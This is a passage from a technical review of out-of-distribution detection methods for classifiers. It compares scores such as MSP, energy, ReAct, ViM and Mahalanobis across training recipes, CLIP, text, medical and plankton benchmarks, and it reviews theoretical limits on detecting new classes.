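The study plots near-OOD results for each detector but does not list the values or near-OOD ranks. In the plot, most detectors do worst on this group, but the mean ranks do not show whether SCALE recognises new classes better than MSP across recipes. SCALE's proposers measured a 5.3-point near-OOD lead on the standard ResNet-50, but that lead has not yet been tested across recipes.

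The 21% is also an uncertain measure of how much the pairing matters for near-OOD. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, the pairing's share of the variation rose to about a third. They take this as evidence that uniformly poor near-OOD results had partly hidden the pairing's effect. However, most of the rise comes from rescaling. Without the hardest group, differences between groups of test sets shrink to about 7% of the variation, so every other cause gets a larger share. That alone would put the pairing at about 30%.

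In OpenOOD's near-OOD results, ASH scored 4 points higher on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix than on the standard ResNet-50. That difference is nearly twice ASH's gain over MSP on the standard network.

For heavily customised classifiers, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as kNN, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis, because their results vary less with the training recipe. However, a detector with stable results can still be worse than MSP. On OpenOOD's standard ResNet-50, kNN was 5 points behind MSP at near-OOD.

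### How training recipes upset ReAct and ASH

ReAct and ASH depend on the size and spread of activations in the penultimate layer, and modern training recipes change both. Mixup trains on a weighted average of two images and gives their labels the same weights:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

With λ = 0.7, a blend of a dog image and a cat image has the target "70% dog, 30% cat". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label in proportion to area. In both cases, the training loss penalises near-certain predictions on mixed images.

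Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence on ordinary images too. It takes a small share ε of the target probability away from the correct class and spreads it over all C classes. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by

log(0.9001 / 0.0001) ≈ 9.1

With ordinary labels, a larger gap between the correct class's logit and the others always reduces the loss a little further. Label smoothing sets a point beyond which widening the gap no longer reduces the loss, so training pushes less towards very large logits and activations.

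Krumpl and colleagues found that Mixup and CutMix shortened the feature vectors and reduced their spread, and that CutMix also made more of the activations close to zero. All these effects were much larger with TorchVision 2, which increased the share of near-zero activations more than a hundredfold.

ReAct was designed for a pattern in which familiar images have fairly even activations and unfamiliar ones have lower averages with occasional spikes. It caps the spikes, which helps only when that pattern holds. Very sparse features also make the cap hard to set. If 95% of activations are close to zero, a cap at the 90th percentile is also close to zero and erases nearly everything, while a cap at the 99th percentile leaves most of the remaining activations unchanged.

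ASH has a related problem because its scaling factor depends on how much of the total activation remains after pruning. If the largest tenth of the activations holds 99% of the total for both familiar and new images, every image gets a factor of about exp(1/0.99), or 2.75. The factor then no longer helps to tell new images from familiar ones.

The damage to ReAct is easy to see on the iNaturalist plants. The table gives FPR95, where lower is better:

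| Training recipe | Maximum logit | ReAct | ReAct's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.62 | 16.75 | 13.87 |
| Mixup | 57.70 | 40.46 | 17.24 |
| CutMix | 70.93 | 58.51 | 12.42 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52 | 88.55 | −11.03 |

Mixup and CutMix made ReAct much worse, but they hurt the maximum logit, which does no clipping, about as much. ReAct kept its advantage under both recipes and lost it only under TorchVision 2. So the change in activation patterns can't fully explain the drop under mixup and CutMix. These two recipes seem to bring the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images closer together, which hurts any score computed from them. Since the plants are a far-OOD set, the size of the effect on new classes in general is still unknown.

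This finding is somewhat at odds with the work on open-set recognition, where label smoothing and augmentation were part of the improved baseline. The two studies used different networks, datasets and training recipes, so their findings can both be right. The techniques grouped under "better training" have very different effects on the features.

### Neural collapse and the choice of detector

If the features decide which detector works, we should be able to pick a detector by measuring the features first. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried this in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch, and on vision transformers (ViTs) that they fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The familiar data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with its original classes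 and with 20 broader ones) and Tiny ImageNet. They used CLIP to measure how far each OOD set was from the familiar images, then grouped the sets into near, mid and far.

On VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call margin-based scores, were most often in the leading group for near-OOD data. For data further from the training set, geometry-based scores led. These included CTM, which compares the direction of an image's features with the class means, and fDBD, which uses distance to the decision boundaries.

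The ranking was different for the fine-tuned ViTs. Scores that measure how poorly the main directions of the training features reconstruct an image, or how much of the image lies outside those directions, were in the leading groups at every distance. They dominated on mid-OOD data, but on near-OOD data ViM and reconstruction error shared the lead with the maximum logit, Mahalanobis++ and others, depending on the training data.

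"Near" is a looser label in this study than in ImageNet-OOD. The OOD images are scenes, textures and house numbers, including a resized version of LSUN, so even the closest sets come from different sources than the familiar data. The leading groups are based on statistical tests on ranks, which identify the scores that are hard to distinguish from the best one but don't measure any margin over MSP. The results are good evidence that the architecture changes the ranking, but much weaker evidence that any score recognises new classes better than MSP.

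Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect the rankings to neural collapse, the clustering of features around their class means. In a fully collapsed network, the class means are also evenly spread, and the final layer's weight vectors point along them.

Their VGG-13s were close to this state, while the fine-tuned ViTs were far from it. Collapse makes class means and boundaries a good summary of the familiar data, so it makes sense that scores based on them do well. When the features of a class remain spread out, its mean describes them less well, and it may be better to check whether the image fits the overall shape of the training features.

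To predict a shortlist, they measured collapse in eight ways on each network's training data. For each detector, they used a logistic regression on these measurements to estimate its probability of being in the leading group, and shortlisted it if the probability was at least 50%. They fitted the regressions on VGG-13s and tested them on ResNet-18s, without using any OOD images for the ResNet-18s.

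The test measured how far the best detector on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22. For near-OOD, the shortfall was 0.93 on the study's error measure, 55% less than the 2.08 from always using CTM, the best fixed choice. This comparison favours the shortlist, which contained about eight detectors and was scored on whichever did best. A random shortlist of the same size had a shortfall of 1.46, so the measurements of collapse account for the reduction from 1.46 to 0.93. An engineer would still have to choose among about eight detectors.

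The method has also worked on only a narrow range of classifiers so far. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned ViTs, random shortlists did about as well as the predicted ones.

### How normalisation rescued the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis detector is among the most erratic detectors, with a near-OOD AUROC of 79.0% on a ViT and 55.4% on a ResNet-50. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) attributes much of this inconsistency to the length of the feature vectors, which can correlate strongly with the Mahalanobis score. The ordinary detector accepts OOD images with short feature vectors.

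A detector that measures distance from the class mean can rate an image as familiar because its feature vector is short. Suppose the features have 100 dimensions, rescaled so that familiar images vary around their class mean with a variance of 1 in each dimension. A typical familiar image then has a squared distance of about 100 from its class mean, because the small deviations add up. Suppose also that the class mean has a length of 5. An image with almost no activation sits near the origin, at a squared distance of about 25 from the class mean, so the detector ranks it as more familiar than a typical familiar image.

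The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length, as kNN does. The detector then estimates the class means and covariance from the normalised training features, and measures distances from those means to the test image's normalised features. An image with a short feature vector is therefore no longer closer to every class. The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread, and according to *Mahalanobis++*, normalised features fit that assumption better.

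In Shin and Kim's near-OOD results, normalisation raised the detector's AUROC by 19 points on ResNet-50 but still left it slightly behind MSP. On the ViT, where the original version already worked, the gain was less than a point.

Results on other networks are also mixed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the normalised version beat the original in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on fine-tuned ViTs, but it rarely reached the leading group on either. On their ImageNet models, the normalised version was the single best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other score, and the original was best in 6%.

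Whether magnitude helps depends on the score as well as the network. Keeping it was expected to improve detection with the energy score, while removing it improves detection with the Mahalanobis distance.

### CLIP and other pretrained networks

CLIP can classify images without any training on the classes. An engineer writes each class name into a short caption, and the similarity between the image's vector and each caption's vector serves as that class's logit. Maximum concept matching (MCM) applies softmax with a temperature to these logits and takes the highest probability as the score, so it is MSP applied to CLIP.

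*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduced LogitGap, compares scores on a CLIP model with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the familiar ones. The table gives AUROC, with LogitGap's one setting chosen automatically:

| Score | NINCO | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (softmax) | 73.59 | 79.52 | 78.33 |
| Maximum logit | 74.35 | 77.85 | 78.67 |
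| Energy | 72.04 | 75.58 | 76.77 |
| LogitGap | 76.51 | 81.45 | 80.27 |

The maximum logit performs about as well as softmax on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, and energy does worse than softmax on all three sets. LogitGap beats softmax by 1.9 to 2.9 points. The researchers who proposed LogitGap ran this comparison, so it needs outside confirmation, but the 1.9-point gain on ImageNet-OOD is larger than any that Yang and colleagues found there with convolutional networks. The gain can't come from the overall level of the logits, because LogitGap ignores it.

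The gain over softmax is smaller on other tasks. LogitGap's lead was 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD with 100 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, and 0.8 points for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the new classes.

CLIP has no obvious advantage in these tests. Softmax scores 73.6% on NINCO with CLIP, whereas plain MSP reaches 80.0% with OpenOOD's ResNet-50. On ImageNet-OOD, the best CLIP result is about level with the average for the maximum logit on 13 supervised networks. CLIP's training covered far more than a ResNet-50's, but CLIP learned the 1,000 classes only from their names, and a caption may separate them less sharply than a layer trained on labelled photographs.

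Adapting CLIP to the known classes can make detection worse. CoOp tunes the captions on labelled images so that CLIP classifies the known classes better. With one image per class, this lowered the AUROC on NINCO from 73.6% to 68.8%, and adding LogitGap raised it back to 73.6%. With four images per class, CoOp alone reached 70.2%, still below untuned CLIP.

Pretraining also makes it harder to say which classes are new to a network. CLIP learned from a vast number of captioned pictures, which very probably included many of the objects in ImageNet-OOD and NINCO. These objects are missing from the list of captions the engineer supplied, but they aren't new to the network. The overlap is clearer for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, since SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD take their classes from that collection. Vaze and colleagues noticed it when their ViT didn't follow the link between accuracy and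 detection, because its pretraining had included categories from the supposedly unseen sets.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. A shop that sorts its products with a pretrained network will mostly encounter unfamiliar objects that are common elsewhere, so pretraining helps. For the museum looking for undescribed insects, a test on classes from the pretraining data could be far too optimistic.

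Networks trained without outside data avoid the problem. Krumpl and colleagues tested four ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1K and found that they were more accurate than ResNet-50 but no better at OOD detection on average. This suggests that pretraining, rather than the transformer design, may explain some of the strong results of ViTs elsewhere. However, the average covers all 21 detectors, including activation-editing methods that did very badly on the ViTs, so the other detectors could still have done better on the ViTs than on ResNet-50.

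The 56 ResNet-50s also included one trained with DINO, a self-supervised method, on ImageNet-1K alone. Its accuracy was 75.3% and its mean AUROC 87.5%, slightly below ordinary training. This result may not hold for DINOv2, its successor, which learned from a much larger image collection. There is also the same doubt about which test classes are new to DINOv2.

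## Results on text, medical and biological data

Nearly all the classifiers discussed so far sort photographs of everyday objects. On these photographs, gains over MSP are often large when the source of the images changes, but mostly small when only the classes change. Other kinds of data can show whether this pattern holds more widely, but there is less evidence. As *AP-OOD* (2026) points out, most OOD detectors target vision tasks, and few studies of medical or biological images keep the source fixed.

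### New topics in text

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish new classes from what they call background shift, the counterpart of covariate shift. Moving from film reviews to restaurant reviews is a background shift because the vocabulary changes but "positive" and "negative" are still valid labels.

Two of the tests involved new classes. In the first, the classifier learned the five most frequent categories of HuffPost news articles, and the other 36 were new to it. In the second, it learned four of the 14 categories in DBPedia, a collection of texts from Wikipedia, and the other ten were new. The classifier was RoBERTa, a pretrained language network, and MSP was one of the two scores compared.

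The rival score came from GPT-2, a separate language model that learned to predict the next word in the same training texts but never saw their labels. The score was perplexity, which is high when the model finds a text hard to predict:

perplexity(x) = exp(−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})] / T)

where x₁ to x_T are the words or word pieces of the text.

MSP had an AUROC of 78.9% on the news articles, compared with 60.2% for perplexity, and 88.8% on DBPedia, compared with 75.4%. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs of datasets where mainly the background changed. With short film reviews as the familiar texts and Yelp reviews of businesses as the unfamiliar ones, perplexity scored 98.7% and MSP 57.5%. But the classifier was slightly more accurate on the Yelp reviews than on the film reviews, so flagging them would have discarded correct answers.

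This is because the probability a language model gives a text depends on everything in it, while an ideal classifier ignores whatever doesn't depend on the class. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which 40 of 200 features depend on the class and the other 160 are background. If the background features follow independent normal distributions with a variance of 1, they alone give the log-density of familiar inputs a standard deviation of about 9. That variation can easily hide a change in the 40 class-dependent features.

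None of this is evidence against energy or ViM, because perplexity isn't a post-hoc detector. For that comparison, several scores have to share one classifier, as they do in the baselines that Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, ran for a training method of their own. They used the same split of news categories, and also CLINC, a set of user requests covering 150 intents, with 1,200 requests that fit none of them. The table gives AUROC for RoBERTa and for BERT, an older network of the same kind:

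| Detector | News, RoBERTa | News, BERT | Requests, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.14 | 71.44 | 95.71 |
| Energy | 75.91 | 73.46 | 96.33 |
| ODIN | 75.60 | 71.52 | 96.36 |
| ReAct | 74.46 | 71.99 | 95.71 |
| Mahalanobis | 79.77 | 80.35 | 97.55 |

The shift is mainly semantic in both datasets, and Mahalanobis still beats MSP by 5.6 and 8.9 points on the news articles, much more than any detector gained on ImageNet-OOD. Mahalanobis had no settings to tune here, whereas Kim and colleagues tuned ODIN and ReAct on the test data, which makes their small gains look even less impressive.

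Mahalanobis's lead calls for caution, however, because Arora and colleagues got 78.9% from MSP on the same news categories with the same size of RoBERTa, almost 5 points more than Kim and colleagues did. One difference is that Kim and colleagues trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) rather than three, and at twice the learning rate. Mahalanobis might also have improved with Arora and colleagues' training settings, so its lead could have survived, but changing those settings may improve results nearly as much as changing the detector.

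The news categories may also overlap, with some articles fitting either the familiar or the unseen group. Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-count classifier on examples from both groups, as a rough upper limit on what a detector could achieve. It reached 99.6% on DBPedia but only 72.0% on the news articles, below MSP.

The shift labels in this literature also need checking. Kim and colleagues count a set of edited film reviews as semantic shift, but the edits only turn positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa, so every edited review still belongs to a known class. All the post-hoc scores they tried got about 60% on this set, but that result doesn't measure recognition of new classes.

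A newer benchmark, *Text Meets Topology* (2025), covers texts linked in a network, such as scientific papers that cite each other. On one such network, Cora, Mahalanobis had an area under the precision-recall curve of 37.1% on texts altered with synonyms, compared with 96.1% for MSP and 95.0% for energy. Synonyms don't create new classes, so this doesn't repeat the news test, but it shows that Mahalanobis isn't always the better score for text.

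### Medical images

The medical results look like the strongest case against MSP. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 post-hoc detectors on three tasks:

- A ResNet-50 sorts small crops of stained tumour tissue into dividing cells, lookalikes and everything else.
- A ResNet-18 recognises six surgical instruments, or the absence of any, in video frames of gallbladder operations.
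- A 3D network distinguishes healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans.

MSP's AUROC averaged 53.2% over the near-OOD sets of all three, hardly better than guessing. ViM averaged 80.7%, and the version of Mahalanobis that combines distances from many layers did best, at 96.1%. Most scores that use only logits or probabilities did about as badly as MSP, and energy did worse, at 48.8%.

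Gutbrod and colleagues use "near-OOD" in an unusual way. They include images whose context differs enough that they expect the classifier to become unreliable, whether or not the labels change. For the tissue task, the near-OOD images show other types of cancer, some of them in dogs. The label "dividing cell" still applies in a different tumour, so by the definition used for photographs this is closer to covariate shift than to a new class. The near-OOD images for the brain task include CT scans of people from the same study, who are still either healthy or ill with Alzheimer's.

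The separate results for each dataset in *OpenMIBOOD* make it possible to look at what changed in each case:

| Test images | What changes | MSP | ViM | Mahalanobis, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, other scanners | Source | 53.37 | 59.73 | 99.19 |
| Tissue, other cancer (domain 5) | Cancer type | 60.16 | 61.97 | 71.50 |
| Tissue, other cancer (domain 7) | Cancer type | 53.71 | 50.65 | 73.78 |
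| Gallbladder surgery, new instruments | Class and source | 61.67 | 68.44 | 96.65 |
| Robotic kidney surgery on pigs | Class and source | 34.61 | 91.73 | 99.87 |
| Brain MRI, other scanner | Source | 54.54 | 97.63 | 100.00 |
| Brain MRI, strokes | Condition and source | 63.28 | 98.19 | 98.47 |
| Brain CT | Source | 47.94 | 100.00 | 99.94 |

Domains 5 and 7 come from the same institute as the training tissue, with the same scanner and staining. On these domains, ViM's average is slightly below MSP's. The all-layer Mahalanobis detector scores just over 70%, compared with 99% when only the scanner changes. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that its lead depends heavily on covariate shift, which early layers tend to pick up.

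The all-layer detector still leads MSP by 11 and 20 points on those two domains. Tuning may explain part of the lead, because the detector learns a weight for each layer from examples of familiar and unfamiliar images, and the unfamiliar ones came from the same datasets as the test images. Lee and Kang's experiments with photographs showed that larger fits of this kind can transfer badly to datasets that weren't used for fitting.

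ViM scores 98% at detecting strokes, a disease new to the classifier, but it scores almost the same on healthy and Alzheimer's brains from a different scanner. The stroke scans come from other research groups, so the score could reflect either the lesions or the scanners. New instruments in gallbladder surgery are a better test, since the type of operation stays the same and Gutbrod and colleagues removed the instruments the classifier already knew. ViM leads MSP by 6.8 points there, though the videos come from a different collection, which may also affect the result.

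MSP still fails in the pig surgery, where the classifier labelled many unfamiliar robotic tools "grasper" with an average confidence of 94%. The average was 79% for familiar frames that it labelled "grasper". MSP's AUROC is 35%, so it usually rates the new tools as more familiar than the old ones. Energy is much worse, at 14%. The new tools' features lie close to the grasper class, so skipping the softmax can't help.

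The small number of classes is probably part of the problem. With only two classes, MSP, temperature scaling and GEN all rank the brain scans by the gap between the two logits, and their AUROCs agree to the second decimal place. A network trained only to tell Alzheimer's from healthy ageing won't necessarily give low confidence to a scan showing a stroke. The features keep more information than the logits, which may be why Gutbrod and colleagues find that feature-based scores lead on medical images but not on ImageNet. They suggest that the features of familiar images also form more compact groups when there are few classes and the images vary less.

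Gutbrod and colleagues argue that a hospital may well want a warning when the scanner changes, because medical classifiers often generalise poorly from limited training data. On that view, ViM succeeds when it flags images from the other scanner. But these classifiers also make mistakes on familiar images, where their F1 scores (a balance of precision and recall) are only 74% to 82%. The benchmark doesn't test whether a detector catches those mistakes, so a hospital that wants to catch wrong diagnoses needs a different measurement. For photographs, MSP was usually the best score for catching a classifier's mistakes.

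### Plankton and apple leaves

Plankton images provide a cleaner test. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, divided the 92 categories of one collection from Daya Bay, in southern China. Classifiers learned 54 of them. Another 26, mostly larval stages and less common organisms, were the new classes, and 12 categories of bubbles, fragments and particles formed a more distant group. A third group came from ordinary datasets such as CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The table gives AUROC for some of the 22 detectors:

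| Detector | New organisms | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.41 | 93.54 | 87.58 |
| Energy | 94.73 | 87.53 | 94.05 |
| GEN | 95.33 | 92.41 | 89.77 |
| kNN | 94.85 | 95.17 | 98.13 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.40 | 96.67 | 99.98 |
| ViM | 96.26 | 97.57 | 99.97 |

ViM beats MSP by 1.9 points on new organisms, 4.0 on bubbles and 12.4 on unrelated images. Mahalanobis does worse than MSP on the organisms but is almost perfect on the unrelated images. The pattern is much the same as on ImageNet, though this collection has a single kind of subject and a single source for the first two groups.

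MSP already puts most pairs in the right order, so the 1.9-point gain removes about a third of its errors. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar plankton, MSP accepts 35.3% of the new organisms, ViM 23.1% and Energy 23.6%. Energy would therefore be nearly as good as ViM for a monitoring station that uses this threshold, although its AUROC is only 0.3 points above MSP's.

However, the comparison is flawed because Han and colleagues trained nine types of network, three times each, and report each detector on whichever network gave it the best test result. ViM's result on new organisms comes from DenseNet-169 and MSP's from DenseNet-121. An engineer choosing a detector for a single network could see a larger or smaller difference.

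*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) used apple leaves, which could have made an equally good test if Shah had held out a disease. The classifier, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, learned to distinguish four leaf conditions and "healthy". The 15,675 leaf photographs were split between training and testing. The unfamiliar images were cars, textures and flowers, so the shift is both semantic and covariate in every case.

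Softmax confidence (MSP) had an AUROC of 48.2% on cars, 77.5% on textures and 41.5% on flowers. Energy, the only other post-hoc score in the study, got 51.6%, 77.7% and 40.4%. Both scores tended to rank flowers as more familiar than the apple leaves, even though the classifier's balanced accuracy on leaves was 93%. Fine-tuning the network with the energy loss and 1,600 outlier images raised the flower result to 95.2%, but this is retraining, not a post-hoc method, and flowers are very different from leaves with an unknown disease.

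### Margins when the source stays the same

Five of these tests keep the source of the data roughly constant, and the news test ran on two networks. The table shows the gain or loss against MSP in AUROC points. Mahalanobis here means the ordinary version, which uses only the penultimate features:

| Test | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News categories, RoBERTa | +1.77 | +5.63 | not tested |
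| News categories, BERT | +2.02 | +8.91 | not tested |
| User requests, RoBERTa | +0.62 | +1.84 | not tested |
| New plankton | +0.32 | −1.01 | +1.85 |
| Other cancer (domain 5) | +0.74 | +3.51 | +1.81 |
| Other cancer (domain 7) | +1.26 | −1.26 | −3.06 |

Energy beats MSP every time, but never by much more than 2 points. When the source changes as well, Energy ranges from 6.5 points ahead of MSP on images unrelated to plankton to 20 points behind on the pig surgery data. ViM's lead there reaches 57 points. The results agree fairly well with those on photographs, except for the news articles, where the experiment should be replicated with a carefully trained baseline.

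The medical results are especially uncertain because the samples are small. The tissue test has only 251 crops from familiar classes, so an AUROC near 57% would have a standard error of about 1.7 points even if the crops were independent. They come from just five slides, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even if the detectors share part of this error, a difference of 1 or 2 points between them is weak evidence that one is better.

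This problem is more serious in the surgical task, because all 427 familiar test frames come from a single operation that supplied no training images. The frames with light smoke come from five operations, four of which also supplied training images. MSP rates the smoky frames as more familiar than the clear ones about three times out of four, possibly because the classifier was trained on images from most of the same operations. If the held-out operation looks unusual, it lowers the AUROC on every unfamiliar set in the task.

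The text figures are averages over five training runs and the plankton figures over three, but each medical classifier was trained only once. On ImageNet, changing the training recipe of a ResNet-50 changed the ranking of the detectors, so the medical rankings could also change if the classifiers were trained again.

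## Theoretical limits of scores taken from a classifier

In the pig-surgery test, the unfamiliar tools had features close to those of a known instrument, and energy did even worse than MSP. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such failures are unavoidable for any detector that relies on a classifier trained only on the known classes. Scores based on probabilities or logits measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label fits, while scores based on features measure how far an image lies from the training images in feature space. Neither measures whether the image belongs to a new class, although images from new classes often produce uncertain predictions or unusual features.

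Li and colleagues' simplest experiments use small CIFAR-10 classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on images of dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%. A smaller network trained only on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

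Familiar images can also cause errors. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the classifier splits its probability among them even though nothing in the picture is new. When only these photographs were used as the familiar data, logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of about 60%.

Two of the other examples are weaker. Logit-based scores were close to chance on the "striped" images in Textures, but many of those images show zebras, a known class, so high confidence may be correct. In the second example, a language network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a collection based on image captions, at the usual threshold. SNLI uses the same three labels as the network's training data, so a detector of new classes should accept those pairs.

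### An example with one feature

Suppose two numbers describe each image, u for how furry the object is and v for the length of its snout. The known classes are cats, with u around 1, and trucks, with u around −1. Both have v around 0. Fur alone separates them, so a classifier can keep h = u and discard v. Dogs are a new class with the same distribution of u as cats but a larger v.

The distribution of h is the same for dogs as for cats, so the distribution of any score computed from h is too. This includes MSP, energy, Mahalanobis, kNN and any future score. The AUROC for cats against dogs is therefore exactly 50%.

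The AUROC against all familiar images can be higher. If fur separates trucks from animals perfectly, the score −u ranks every truck as more familiar than every dog, but it cannot tell cats from dogs. With equal numbers of cats and trucks, its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. With 1,000 equally common classes, a score that failed in this way on only one of them could reach an AUROC of 99.95%. A detector can therefore have a high average AUROC and still be completely unable to tell a new class from its closest known relative.

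Real classes usually overlap only in part. Let δ be the total variation distance between the distributions of h for cats and dogs, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For any score that uses only h, the AUROC for cats against dogs then satisfies

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + δ − δ²/2

With δ = 0.2, no score can exceed 68%.

The example proves that a detector can't recover information that its input lacks. It doesn't prove that real networks discard v, because they may keep features that their labels don't require. It also doesn't apply to detectors that use earlier layers, a second network or the image itself, where v may still be present. Where the features of two classes differ, one function of h can be much better than another at telling them apart.

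### Semantic difference space

Long and colleagues try to work out which features a classifier discards. In their simplest model, the images of each known class form a round cloud (a Gaussian distribution) about a centre μ_k, and all the clouds have the same size. The semantic difference space S contains the directions in which the centres differ:

S = span{μ_1 − μ_2, …, μ_{C−1} − μ_C}

The directions at right angles to S make up the covariate space. Long and colleagues prove that a linear classifier, trained with the usual loss and a penalty on large weights, ends up with zero weight on the covariate space. If a new class differs from a known one only in the covariate space, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both. The proof assumes balanced classes and a plausible but unproven link between the sign of each weight and its effect on the predictions.

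This result describes an endpoint that training may not reach. At the initial learning rate and penalty used in their image experiments, the proof would guarantee only that the irrelevant weights halve about every 139,000 steps. For non-linear networks, Long and colleagues prove that sensitivity to an irrelevant input approaches zero as the training loss approaches zero. That proof assumes the inputs are independent and the sensitivity is constant within the region considered. They present this second result as a conceptual extension, not a full account of deep networks.

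With C classes, S has at most C − 1 dimensions, so finer labels should make more new classes detectable. Long and colleagues tested this on dog breeds from ImageNet. One set of ResNet-50s learned 100 breeds as a single "dog" class alongside 99 other classes, and another set learned the 100 breeds as separate classes. The detectors then had to tell the known breeds from 26 new ones. The table gives AUROC averaged over three training runs:

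| Detector | Breeds merged | Breeds separate |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.4 | 74.0 |
| ODIN | 52.6 | 75.4 |
| Energy | 52.2 | 76.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 50.7 | 76.3 |
| kNN | 50.3 | 75.4 |
| SCALE | 51.5 | 74.3 |
| GradNorm | 50.1 | 58.9 |

Labelling the breeds separately instead of merging them raised MSP's AUROC by 22.6 points. The best of nine alternative detectors beat MSP by 2.3 points with separate labels, and none did much better than chance with merged labels.

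A second experiment, on DomainNet, changed what the labels described. MSP detected new objects with an AUROC of 75.1% when the networks were trained to classify objects, but only 51.4% when they were trained to classify the style of the same pictures.

However, the networks that learned objects still reacted to style. MSP detected quick line drawings, a style missing from training, with an AUROC of 80.4%, and ODIN reached 93.8%. Long and colleagues explain this by saying that the drawings also differ within S, and the networks did classify only 14.5% of them correctly. That may be right, but nobody can calculate S directly for a deep network, and the theory becomes hard to refute if researchers infer S from what the network detects.

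### Domain feature collapse

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, make a similar argument about changes of source for classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as satellite photographs. Features typical of satellite photographs would help a detector reject a chest X-ray, but they don't help the classifier tell forest from river.

Their theorem assumes that the domain features x_d are independent of the features that determine the class. It also assumes that training finds a representation z with enough information to predict the label and nothing more. Under these assumptions,

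I(x_d; z) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The representation then reveals nothing about the domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues accept that real training may not compress this far, and they use Fano's inequality, which relates information to error rates, for the partial case. Good detection of other domains proves that some domain information remains. Poor detection doesn't prove that it has gone, because the detector may simply fail to use it.

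They tested the idea on 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite images, stained tissue, food and playing cards. In each one, they held out a random third of the classes and repeated the experiment with five different splits. The held-out classes come from the same source as the known ones, so they also make a good test of new-class detection. The table gives the average AUROC for fine-tuned ResNet-50s, without one outlying dataset of rocks:

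| Detector | Held-out classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.3 | 87.4 |
| Energy | 78.0 | 87.6 |
| ReAct | 74.4 | 84.9 |
| kNN | 76.1 | 91.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.4 | 94.4 |
| kNN on an untuned DINOv2 | 65.1 | 99.6 |

Mahalanobis leads MSP by 7 points on other domains but by only 0.1 on held-out classes. Its score of 94.4% on other domains shows that the fine-tuned networks kept a good deal of domain information, so the collapse is partial at most. DINOv2 without fine-tuning is almost perfect on other domains and much worse on held-out classes, which supports the idea that the two tasks need different features.

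The averages don't show the large differences between datasets. On colon tissue, ReAct accepted 39.0% of the images from held-out classes at the usual threshold, while MSP accepted 59.1%. On satellite images, ReAct accepted 55.5% and MSP 41.3%.

### When detection is learnable

Another theoretical question is whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends results on this question from *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). It considers a permitted collection of pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar distribution. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best achievable error for every pair. The number of examples needed to get that close must have a limit that holds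 for all the pairs.

If the collection includes every possible pair of known-class and new-class distributions, detection isn't learnable, because some pairs overlap. Even without overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR images, so the guarantee means little in practice.

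Fang and colleagues also find more favourable conditions, which they expect to hold when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both class and style. Their theory is less reassuring for new classes in the same style. They conclude that no single algorithm will work in every setting.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples vary from pair to pair. It proves that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs still does not guarantee learnability, but that a minimum gap between them does. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from all familiar ones, a detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples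 are added.

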